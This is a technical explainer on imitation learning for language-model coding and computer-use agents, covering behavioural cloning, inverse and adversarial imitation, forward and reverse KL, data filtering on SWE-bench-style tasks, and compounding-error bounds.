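# Imitation learning for language model agents after supervised fine-tuning: behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation

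## What is the gap between an expert's demonstrations and an agent trained on them?

Imitation learning trains an AI system from examples of expert behaviour instead of a hand-written reward. It suits tasks that people can do but can't easily score. Good driving, for instance, is easy to record but very hard to write down as a formula. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give ALVINN, a 1988 driving system that copied human drivers, as an early example. The expert need not be human. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define the expert as any proficient agent, or group of agents, whose behaviour a learner tries to reproduce. For language models, the expert is often a larger language model.

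A language model agent is a language model that acts over several turns, calling tools and reading what comes back. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote that most such agents relied on expert data at the time, because many environments either give no reliable signal of success, as with websites, or make practice runs slow and resource-intensive. A demonstration is a record of the expert's behaviour, and the student is the model being trained. Many authors call an expert that is itself a model the "teacher". The student usually ends up worse than the expert, and this shortfall is the expert-demonstration gap. The gap has several causes, so a method can remove one completely and still leave the student well behind.

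### A bug-fixing agent

Suppose a user of a date library reports that it turns 29 February into 1 March. An agent gets the report, a copy of the code, and tools to search, read and edit files and run commands. On its first turn, it searches for the parsing function and gets back five file names. It opens one, writes a short script that reproduces the fault, traces the error to a second file, changes three lines there, runs the tests and submits. Real attempts can run much longer. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allow their software agents 40 steps in training and 50 in evaluation.

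Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, set up the notation for this kind of task. The prompt $x$ is the bug report. At turn $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, meaning a tool call together with any reasoning the agent writes before it, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$, such as the output of a test. The state is the whole history so far:

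$$s_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

The state therefore covers what the agent has seen rather than what is on the disk. It excludes any file the agent never opened, and a wrong guess on turn 3 stays in it until the run ends. The trajectory is the complete record of one run, from the prompt to the last observation. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability that a model assigns to each possible next action $a$ in state $s$. Below, $\pi_e$ is the expert's policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's, where $\theta$ is the student's weights.

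A model answering a mathematics question also works in steps, writing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. But each new state is just the old text plus one token, with nothing added from outside, so *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole answer as a single decision. The bug-fixing agent has to make more than one decision, because it doesn't know what the tests will print until it has run them. Researchers have mostly evaluated learned rewards on single answers, and it's unclear how far those results carry over to agents.

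### Learning from a record and learning from a score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts the student so that it gives more probability to what the expert did. With $a_t^*$ for the expert's recorded action, the student minimizes

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid s_t)$$

over all the states in the demonstrations. In practice this is next-token prediction on the expert's text. Standard agent training counts only the tokens that the expert wrote, as *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) explains. The search results and test outputs remain in the student's context, but the student gets no training in predicting them.

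Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The student makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a number called the reward, and training makes the actions in high-reward attempts more likely. For software, the reward can come from a verifier, a program that checks the result and returns 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. This set-up is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

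A common algorithm for it is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The student attempts the same task $G$ times and receives rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Each attempt then gets an advantage, which is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets +1.73 and each failing one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in passing attempts more likely and those in failing attempts less likely. The group's average serves as the baseline, for which an older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model about the same size as the policy. Some researchers don't divide by the standard deviation, as in *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), which would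 make the values +0.75 and −0.25.

In multi-turn work, every action in a trajectory usually shares the same advantage, so a sensible search on turn 1 of a failed run is penalised as much as the bad edit on turn 20. When all the attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero and, as *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) points out, the group contains no success to reinforce.

Groups of attempts with identical rewards are common on hard tasks. If the student solves a task with probability $p$, *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the chance that all $G$ attempts in a group earn the same reward as $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which is 66% at a 5% success rate and eight attempts. Extra attempts can help: in the same work, the agent failed 112 tasks in all four trials, but 70 of them produced a mixture of passes and failures when it got 16 attempts at each. They helped less on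 the bug-fixing tasks in *SWE-growth* (2026). On 22.8% of those tasks, the student failed all eight attempts while a stronger model succeeded in at least half of its own. With four attempts each, the share was 23.3%, so doubling the attempts barely reduced it. Demonstrations are presumably most useful on these tasks.

### Two ways to measure distance from the expert

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the answer depends on which of the two supplies the samples. Forward KL averages over the expert's actions and reverse KL over the student's:

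$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_e}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_e(a \mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_e) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_e(a \mid s)}\right]$$

Say that at some point in the repair the expert is equally ready to run the failing test or to search the code, and very occasionally deletes the test. Here are two imperfect students, with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

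| | Run the test | Search the code | Delete the test | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The spread-out student has the lower forward KL, although it deletes the test a third of the time, while the narrow student has the lower reverse KL, although it almost never makes one of the expert's two normal moves. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, call these tendencies mode-covering and mode-seeking, respectively. The choice of divergence matters mainly for a student too small to match the expert everywhere, since a perfect copy scores zero on both.

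SFT on the expert's samples amounts to minimizing forward KL. Training is "on-policy" when the text or situations come from the current student. On-policy distillation usually minimizes reverse KL instead. The student generates the output, and the expert model scores each token by $\log \pi_e - \log \pi_\theta$, which is positive when the expert assigns the token a higher probability than the student does.

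### Three families of method

Behavioural cloning trains the student to predict the expert's recorded actions in the states the expert visited. It needs only these recordings, and for language models it is the same as supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is near-optimal. The student then uses reinforcement learning to improve its own attempts according to that reward.

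Adversarial imitation trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish expert outputs from student outputs. The student learns to produce outputs that the discriminator can't distinguish from the expert's, using the discriminator's score in place of the missing reward.

The distinction between IRL and adversarial imitation is blurred, and authors use the names inconsistently. Ho and Ermon (2016) started adversarial imitation with GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, which learns a policy directly from the demonstrations without first inferring what the expert was trying to achieve. A year later, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) kept the adversarial training but aimed to learn a reward that researchers could reuse in a changed environment. An ordinary discriminator is poorly suited to this because it has little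 left to distinguish once the student resembles the expert. *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (2022) states that a converged discriminator can't serve as the reward for training a new policy from scratch.

Work on language models also uses the term IRL inconsistently. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a policy against a critic that distinguishes its answers from the expert's, and calls this IRL. Sun and van der Schaar use the term more broadly, to include learning rewards from people's choices between two answers. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, by contrast, classify adversarial methods separately from IRL.

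Purpose distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) from adversarial imitation better than technique does, and *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) draws the distinction this way. IRL is meant to learn a reusable reward that explains the expert's behaviour, while adversarial imitation needs only a training signal and can discard the discriminator when training ends. By this criterion, *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that counts as IRL despite its adversarial training, because the learned reward is also used after training to rerank answers and locate the first step where the reasoning went wrong.

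### What the expert leaves behind, and what the trainer can still ask for

The richest demonstration is a full trajectory with every command, every observation and the expert's written reasoning about what to do next. Often the reasoning is missing, as in a terminal log of a human developer at work, which contains only the actions. A final answer on its own is poorer still, but for software this is what exists in bulk, since public repositories are full of accepted patches with no record of the search that led to them. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses such reference answers, with no expert reasoning and no verifier.

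The trainer's access to the expert matters as much as what the demonstrations contain. With a fixed file of demonstrations, the trainer can learn only from what the expert happened to do. An expert who is still available can look at a student's half-finished repair and supply the next action. If the expert is a model whose probabilities the trainer can read, each query provides far more information than a single action. For example, it might show that the expert was equally likely to run the test or search the code, where a log would show only the action it chose. Li and colleagues note that this isn't possible with closed models such as Gemini and GPT, which don't expose those probabilities. Token-by-token comparison also tends to require that the expert and student split text into the same tokens, an assumption that *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) makes explicitly.

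The trainer may also have an environment in which the student can practise. For bug fixing, that means a copy of the repository in which the student can safely run commands. But an environment may not show whether the student succeeded. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a web form that appears to go through but doesn't show whether the agent filled in each field correctly. A repository with a good test suite lets the student practise and also checks its work, which helps explain why so much agent research uses software tasks.

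### Four parts of the gap

An agent trained on an expert's demonstrations can reach states the expert never met. For example, a coding agent might edit the wrong file, one that the whole library imports, and the next test run prints two hundred errors. The expert never broke that file, so no demonstration shows how to recover, and the agent's next move is close to a guess. This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the agent reaches by itself is called covariate shift. It gets worse on longer tasks, because one error leads to states in which further errors are more likely.

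**The student may be unable to represent the expert.** Researchers call an expert realizable if some setting of the student's weights would reproduce the expert's policy, and many experts aren't realizable. Suppose the expert reads six files and goes straight to the three faulty lines, while a much smaller student loses track after two files. The student might still manage the repair by adding print statements and testing one guess at a time, but the demonstrations don't teach this slower route because the expert never uses it. Zhang and colleagues prove that training on a fixed dataset can be limited in this way, because the expert may give too little probability to the responses that the student could learn. Their proof covers a single decision, with no later turns in which errors could accumulate, so this problem is separate from covariate shift. Their experiments used arithmetic puzzles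 and mathematics questions, not multi-turn agents. SFT students matched an expert that was their own base model after reinforcement learning, but fell well short when the training solutions came from an expert they couldn't represent.

Demonstrations can leave out the expert's reasoning. The accepted patch for the date bug changes three lines. It doesn't show the script that reproduced the fault, the two files that turned out to be irrelevant, or how the developer traced the error to the leap-year check. A student trained to output the patch straight from the bug report has to do in one step what took the expert twenty turns. A log of actions is better, but the student still has to guess why the expert opened a particular file next. Even a student as large as the expert could lack the reasoning it needs.

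**Demonstrations don't show how good the alternatives would have been.** A demonstration records only one action in each state. If the expert ran the failing test, the record doesn't show that searching the code would have worked just as well, or that deleting the test would have been disastrous. The SFT loss treats both only as actions the expert didn't take. The missing quantity is each action's advantage, which *When to Follow the Teacher* defines as the student's expected reward after taking the action minus its expected reward from acting as it usually does.

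By that standard, some of the expert's actions are bad to copy. Rewriting the whole parser may work well for an expert who will finish the job but badly for a student who will get stuck halfway. Measuring an action's value to the student directly takes a lot of computation, because the trainer has to return the student to that exact state, make it take the action, and let it continue to the end, preferably several times. A verifier provides only part of this information because it scores whole runs. As Wu and colleagues point out, a failed attempt that found the faulty code and one that achieved almost nothing both receive zero.

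## How does behavioural cloning train an agent, and what data does it need?

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to take the same action an expert took, given the same history. Each turn of the expert's trajectory is one training example, so a 20-turn repair of the date library supplies 20 examples. Most of the work is in getting trajectories that are good enough to copy.

### From expert runs to training data

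The trainer first needs tasks, each with a runnable copy of the code and tests that can check a fix. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 tasks from real issues in 11 Python repositories. Getting the old versions of these projects to run took about 200 hours of human work. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, needed only about 20 hours for 50,000 tasks, because they installed each of 128 repositories once and then added bugs to the working code. They used language models and scripts to create the bugs, and kept those that broke a previously passing test. Creating the tasks cost $1,360.

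An expert, usually a stronger language model, then attempts the tasks. Rejection sampling keeps only the attempts whose final patch passes the tests. For SWE-smith, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 tasks, and 6,457 (36%) passed. Easy tasks are overrepresented among the passes, and Yang and colleagues found that training on many solutions to the same easy task made the student worse. They kept at most three per task, which left 5,016 trajectories. Each attempt had a spending limit of $2, so the collection can't have cost much more than $36,000, or about $7 per trajectory kept.

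The trainer then converts the trajectories into the student's format, because models use different system prompts and write their tool calls differently. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) rewrite the system prompts and tool calls to match the student's before training. Otherwise the student could learn to write calls that don't work in its own scaffold, which is the program that gives the model its prompt, runs its tool calls and returns the results.

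### The loss, token by token

Let $y_1, \dots, y_n$ be all the tokens in a trajectory. The mask $m_j$ is 1 for tokens the expert wrote and 0 for the prompt and the environment's output. The SFT loss is then

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_j m_j} \sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j})$$

where $y_{<j}$ means everything before token $j$, including the masked tokens. This is the earlier loss over actions, split into tokens and averaged. Because the whole trajectory is one sequence, the trainer can compute the loss for every turn in a single pass.

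Suppose the expert's next action has three tokens: `pytest`, the name of a test file, and a marker that ends the action. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

| Expert's token | Student's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| `pytest` | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| `test_parse.py` | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| End of action | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The losses add up to 2.41, an average of 0.80. The student's probability of writing the complete action is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09, and −log 0.09 is also 2.41, so lowering the total loss makes the expert's exact action more likely. Most of the possible improvement is in the file name: doubling its probability to 0.4 would remove 0.69 from the loss, while raising the end marker's probability to 1 would remove only 0.11.

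The student gives the expert's file name a probability of 0.2, so the loss on it is 1.61. The loss would be the same whether the other 0.8 went to the folder containing all the tests, which would have worked just as well, or to a file that doesn't exist. The student also predicts the file name after the expert's `pytest`, even though half the time it would have written something else. It is never trained on the results of its own choices, which is how covariate shift arises.

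### Why this is forward KL

In a given state $s$, the expected loss over the expert's possible actions splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_e}[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)] = H(\pi_e) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_e \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This follows from writing $-\log \pi_\theta$ as $\log(\pi_e/\pi_\theta) - \log \pi_e$ and averaging each term over the expert's actions. The first term gives forward KL, and the second gives the entropy $H(\pi_e)$, which measures how unpredictable the expert is. The student's weights don't affect the entropy, so minimizing the loss also minimizes forward KL. In the earlier example, the expert who usually ran the test or searched the code has an entropy of 0.74, so a perfect copy would have a loss of 0.74 per action rather than zero. The spread-out student has a loss of 1.10, and the difference of 0.36 is its forward KL.

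The same holds for whole trajectories. The probability of a run is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's observation probabilities. The environment responds to a given history and action in the same way whoever is acting, so its terms cancel:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_e \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_e}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}\right]$$

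Here $P_e$ and $P_\theta$ are the distributions over complete runs $\tau$. Masking the environment's tokens therefore loses nothing needed to match the expert, though predicting them might still teach the student something about its tools.

Rejection sampling changes what the student copies. By Bayes' rule, the action frequencies in the filtered data are

$$\pi_e(a \mid s, \text{pass}) = \pi_e(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{pass} \mid s)}$$

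Suppose the expert starts by searching in half its attempts and by editing in the other half, and passes 60% of the time after searching but 30% after editing. If the filter keeps only the attempts that pass, searching makes up two thirds of the first moves in the filtered data. The filter therefore adds some information about which actions work for the expert, but it doesn't measure which actions work for the student.

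### What the demonstrations buy on software tasks

The usual test is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked issues from Python projects. The largest dataset below is Scale-SWE, from *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* by Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026). They had the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 attempt 25,000 tasks five times each and kept 71,498 passing trajectories. The models trained on these datasets are all small research models. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues list a score of 80.0% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is now about a year old.

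| Dataset | Expert | Trajectories | Student | Before SFT | After SFT | Expert's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 491 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 7.0% | 20.6% | 53.0% (Claude) |
| SWE-smith | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.8% | 40.2% | 58.2% |
| Scale-SWE | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71,498 | Qwen3 30B-A3B | 22.0% | 64.0% | 73.1% |

The expert-demonstration gap falls from about 32 points to 18 to 9, but the experts and one of the base models changed along with the number of trajectories. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues also applied their procedure, with the same expert and student, to the older tasks. The student reached 54.6% with SWE-smith's tasks and 54.8% with SWE-Gym's, which had produced a 20.6% student in 2024. Most of the improvement from the first row to the last probably comes from a better expert, a better base model and more attempts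 per task, leaving about nine points for the new tasks and the extra trajectories they allowed.

Comparisons of a few points between papers are also shaky. When Lauffer and colleagues re-evaluated the SWE-smith model, it scored 36.4%, not 40.2%.

Larger models seem to gain more from the same data. Training on SWE-Gym's 491 trajectories added 8.8 points for a model with 7 billion weights and 13.6 points for one with 32 billion. *SWE-Dev* (2025) similarly finds that additional trajectories help larger models more.

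Training partly teaches the student how to behave as an agent. In Pan and colleagues' tests, the 14B model ended 44.9% of its attempts without editing any code before training, and 14.5% afterwards. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 issues, the untrained 32B model solved 3.0% when it had to plan its own work and 19.0% when a scaffold led it through fixed stages. Training raised its score when planning its own work to 15.3%, still below the untrained model's score with fixed stages. The untrained model evidently knew how to fix many of these bugs but couldn't manage a long run by itself.

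### Which passing trajectories to keep

Tests can reject reasonable fixes and accept wrong ones. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited SWE-Gym with two language models and counted an error only when running the code confirmed it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a reasonable fix, for example because the test relied on a private function that the issue didn't mention. Among 1,854 distinct passing patches from a 9B model, 26.1% were wrong, and the audit was inconclusive for another 37.3%. The paper's training experiments used reinforcement learning, but rejection sampling relies on the same tests, so it presumably discards some good demonstrations and keeps some bad ones. A stronger expert may write fewer wrong patches than a 9B model, however.

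A run that ends in a correct patch can also contain bad actions. Lauffer and colleagues filtered trajectories that a student had started and an expert had finished, removing any in which the agent took the same action three times in a row or read files more than about 20 times in a row. For the 32B student, the filter removed only 3.6% of the passing trajectories, but leaving them in lowered the student's score from 40.0% to 36.4%. A loop contributes many nearly identical actions to the loss, so a few such runs can have a large effect.

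Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Prime*, filtered much more aggressively. They started with 32,161 passing trajectories from Qwen3-Coder-480B and kept 10%. Their criteria favoured agents that looked at the code before editing it, tested afterwards, made few failed or repeated calls, and changed little more than the reference fix did. They also penalised agents that found the answer in the repository's version history. Next, a language model divided each remaining trajectory into segments and scored them from 0 to 10 for usefulness, learnability and risk. Segments below 7 stayed in the context but got a mask of 0. These are the students' scores on SWE-bench Verified:

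| Student | All 32,161 | Random 10% | Selected 10% | Selected 10% with weak segments masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 41.4% | 39.6% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 51.0% | 41.2% | 50.2% | 53.2% |

Students trained on whole trajectories selected from the full dataset roughly matched the full-dataset results with a tenth of the data, and masking weak segments then raised their scores above those results. Zheng and colleagues didn't try masking segments in all 32,161 trajectories, so the results don't show that using less data is better by itself. The method is also sensitive to the cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, 8 or 9, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B scored below the 51.0% it got from the full dataset. Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff of 7 using that student on this same benchmark, then used it unchanged for the other two students,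 so the gains of those two are better evidence.

The source of the successful trajectories also matters. Pan and colleagues collected 868 from their own fine-tuned student, added them to the 491 from the experts and retrained the base model. The score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

### Human demonstrations of computer use

For software, trainers can have a strong model produce demonstrations and use tests to check them. Desktop and web tasks rarely come with tests, and models have been weaker at them, so some datasets use demonstrations from human experts. The AgentNet dataset, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *OpenCUA*, contains 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, with an average of 18.6 steps. Nearly half involve web applications. The more than 600 annotators were students, crowd workers and employees of annotation companies. They recorded about ten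 tasks an hour over six months for about $20,000, or roughly $0.90 per task. Calling them experts somewhat overstates their skill, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task.

Converting these recordings takes more work than reformatting tool calls. A single task can produce thousands of mouse and keyboard events, which the OpenCUA software merges into actions such as "click here" or "type this text". The software must also pair each action with a screenshot. A screenshot from the moment of a click would show the cursor already on the button, revealing where to click, so the software uses one from before the mouse started moving.

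A model trained on 27,000 trajectories containing only screenshots and actions completed just 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop tasks. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write the missing reasoning for each step, so the model learned to imitate a person's actions and Claude's reasoning. This cost about $0.60 per task and brought the total cost to around $32,000. Claude also flagged mistaken and redundant steps, which they left out of the loss. With the full recipe, a model trained on the same number of trajectories reached 18.5%. The recipe also changed the screenshot history and mixed in other training data, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the added reasoning.

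For *CUA-Suite*, Nayak, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop applications, from spreadsheets to 3D modelling. They kept continuous video because, they argue, separate screenshots lose the cursor's movement and the feedback between actions. The 55 hours of video average about 20 seconds per task, so an agent would probably learn more from them about operating unfamiliar programs than about carrying out long projects. The paper leaves comparing training on video with training on screenshots to future work.

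Human-recorded datasets that cover only the web are smaller. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Mind2Web has 2,350 tasks, with an average of 7.3 steps each. AgentTrek has 10,398 tasks, but they come from automatically replaying web tutorials rather than recording people.

### What cloning does well

Cloning can teach the student tasks it never solves by itself, where GRPO has no successful attempts to reinforce. A demonstration gives the student an action to imitate at every turn, and the average SWE-Gym trajectory has about 19 turns.

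Behavioural cloning is also simple to run. The trainer needs an environment to collect demonstrations and tests to filter them, but neither during training, so hundreds of copies of a repository don't have to be kept running while the student practises. The trainer can also reuse one file of trajectories for many students. Optimization is stable because the training data stays fixed, whereas in reinforcement learning it changes every time the student does. However, as the repetitive runs showed, the student will also reliably learn bad habits.

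### When many answers are correct

The date bug may have several good fixes. One developer corrects the leap-year check, while another replaces it with a call to the standard library. The user needs only one working fix, but minimising forward KL trains the student to match how often the expert chose each fix, and even each variable name.

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, ask when this matters. Their theory covers single answers, each either correct or incorrect, and a demonstrator who is always correct. They first show when maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, is enough. Suppose the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, finite set $\Pi$ of candidates. With $m$ demonstrations and probability at least $1-\delta$, the student's accuracy then falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

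$$\frac{6 \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{m}$$

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, that is about one percentage point. But the guarantee requires the set of candidate policies to be small and to include one that matches the demonstrator's exact habits, not just its standard of correctness.

Joshi and colleagues then assume only that the rule for what counts as correct comes from a small set, and prove that maximum likelihood can fail. In their first example, every question has two possible answers, A and B. Under the true rule only A is correct, so the demonstrator always answers A. Under the other rule both answers are correct. If the student may use any policy that one of the rules allows, maximising likelihood determines its answers to the training questions but not to new ones, where it may still answer B. A policy can therefore maximise likelihood and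 get nearly every new question wrong. This is a weak objection to SFT in practice, because a neural network that has seen only A would presumably keep answering A.

Their second result is harder to dismiss, because its maximum-likelihood solution is unique. The student now chooses between policies that each spread their probability evenly over all the answers a rule accepts. For example, a question might have 20 possible answers, of which the true rule accepts 11 and a false rule accepts 10. The rules share one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The policy for the true rule gives that answer a probability of 1/11, and the policy for the false rule gives it 1/10. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the false rule, and the student is right only 10% of the time. Each new demonstration strengthens this preference. The failure depends on the demonstrator not being realizable, because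 neither policy gives the same answer every time.

Joshi and colleagues propose an alternative that learns about correctness directly. It gives every candidate rule a weight of 1 and answers each question by choosing the answer whose accepting rules have the most total weight. After seeing the demonstrator's answer, it removes every rule that would reject that answer, then doubles the weight of each remaining rule that would have rejected the learner's own answer. The total weight never increases, while the true rule's weight doubles with every mistake. The number of mistakes therefore can't exceed the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, which is ten for 1,024 rules. In the example with 20 answers, the learner is right from the start, because both rules accept only the shared answer.

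The algorithm has to keep a weight for every possible rule, which is infeasible when every setting of a neural network's parameters is a separate rule. Its guarantee also assumes that a whole response is one action. A bug-fixing agent takes a series of actions, and a first action that differs from the expert's but is equally good leads to different observations. The expert's record may not show what to do next.

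## Why does a cloned agent fall short of its expert?

A student can agree with its expert on 99% of the turns in the demonstrations and still fail far more tasks than the expert does. The classical explanation is that errors compound, because one wrong action leads to unfamiliar states where the student makes more errors. More recent work attributes much of the gap to the student being unable to represent the expert's policy. On a long task, each problem probably makes the other worse.

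### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the student's total loss can grow with the square of the task's length, $H$ turns. Each turn has a loss between 0 (useful) and 1 (wasted). The student's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is the average probability that it departs from the expert's action in states from the expert's own runs.

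If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ on every turn and $H = 50$, the agent completes a run without an error with probability $0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$. If someone put the agent back on the expert's path after each error, it would waste an average of half a turn per run. Without that help, the first error can lead the agent into situations that the demonstrations don't cover. If it wasted every turn from that error on, it would waste an average of 10.9 turns per run.

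An average error rate of 1% can hide something worse. Over 50 turns it adds up to 0.5 errors per run, and all of them could fall on the first turn. Half the runs would then go wrong immediately and waste all 50 turns, for an average loss of 25. That is exactly the general bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state as

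$$C(\pi_\theta) - C(\pi_e) \le H^2 \varepsilon$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost of a run. At 100 turns the bound reaches 100, which is the entire run.

Less extreme cases still produce many extra mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. If it errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous item, it makes 0.5 mistakes on average over 50 items. When it has to use its own predictions as input, their formula gives about 9.4.

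The bound improves if the student has a low error rate in the states it reaches by itself. Let $\varepsilon'$ be that rate, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Ross and colleagues then prove that

$$C(\pi_\theta) - C(\pi_e) \le u H \varepsilon'$$

We can see why by starting with a run that the expert controls throughout, then giving the student the first turn, then the first two, and so on up to all $H$. On each added turn, the student departs from the expert with average probability $\varepsilon'$ and loses at most $u$ when it does.

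With $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and 50 turns, the bound is $0.5u$. Searching the wrong folder wastes one turn, so $u$ is 1 and the average loss is at most half a turn. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a file, even the expert may be unable to finish the job, so $u$ could be close to 50 and the bound returns to 25. Training on the student's own states, as the DAgger algorithm does, therefore has its strongest guarantee when mistakes are reversible.

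Comparing 25 with 0.5 also makes this kind of training look easier than it is, because the two bounds use error rates measured on different states. A student that errs in 1% of the expert's states might err in 10% of the states it reaches itself, and the hard part of training is reducing that 10% to 1%.

### When cloning is enough

The $H^2$ bound limits what a given error rate can cost. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked instead how quickly the loss falls as the student gets more demonstrations. Their main result covers an expert that always takes the same action in the same state. The student chooses among $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, including the expert's, by minimising the SFT loss on $n$ trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

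$$J(\pi_e) - J(\pi_\theta) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and $R$ is the most reward that a run can earn. If all that matters is whether the final patch passes the tests, $R$ is 1. The bound has the same form as the earlier one for single answers, and the same figures (a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$) put the student's success rate at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's. The number of turns doesn't appear in the formula, so this holds for runs of 5 turns or 500.

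Cloning can avoid the compounding. Given the same responses from the environment, the student and the expert produce identical runs until they first disagree. The chance that a run contains a disagreement is therefore the same under either policy, so the expert's runs are enough to estimate it. After a disagreement, the student may do everything wrong, but it can't lose more than $R$. The SFT loss suits this argument because, summed over a run, it measures how likely the student is to reproduce all of the expert's actions.

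Even so, with a 1% error rate per turn, the student in the example departs from the expert in 39% of its 50-turn runs, and could fail every one of those. Reducing that to 1.4% of runs would require an error rate of about 0.03% per turn. Foster and colleagues show that demonstrations can achieve this, and that longer runs don't require more demonstrations.

The formula shows how the loss scales, but it can't predict a real model's score. A million policies is a tiny set. When Joshi and colleagues apply similar bounds to neural networks, they allow up to 32 bits per weight, which would make the limit meaningless for a model with billions of weights and a few thousand trajectories.

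The result also depends on several assumptions:

- **The expert is realizable.** One of the candidate policies has to match the expert exactly.
- **The student uses the same weights on every turn.** Language models do. If a student had a separate policy for each turn, the number of candidates would grow so fast with $H$ that the bound would gain a factor of $H$, and interaction with the expert could then help.
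- **The total reward stays in a fixed range.** If every turn earns up to 1, then $R = H$, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the task. That is still better than the square.
- **The expert is deterministic.** If it samples its actions, as language models usually do, the loss can fall with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. With a reward on every turn, the number needed can grow with $H^2$ again.

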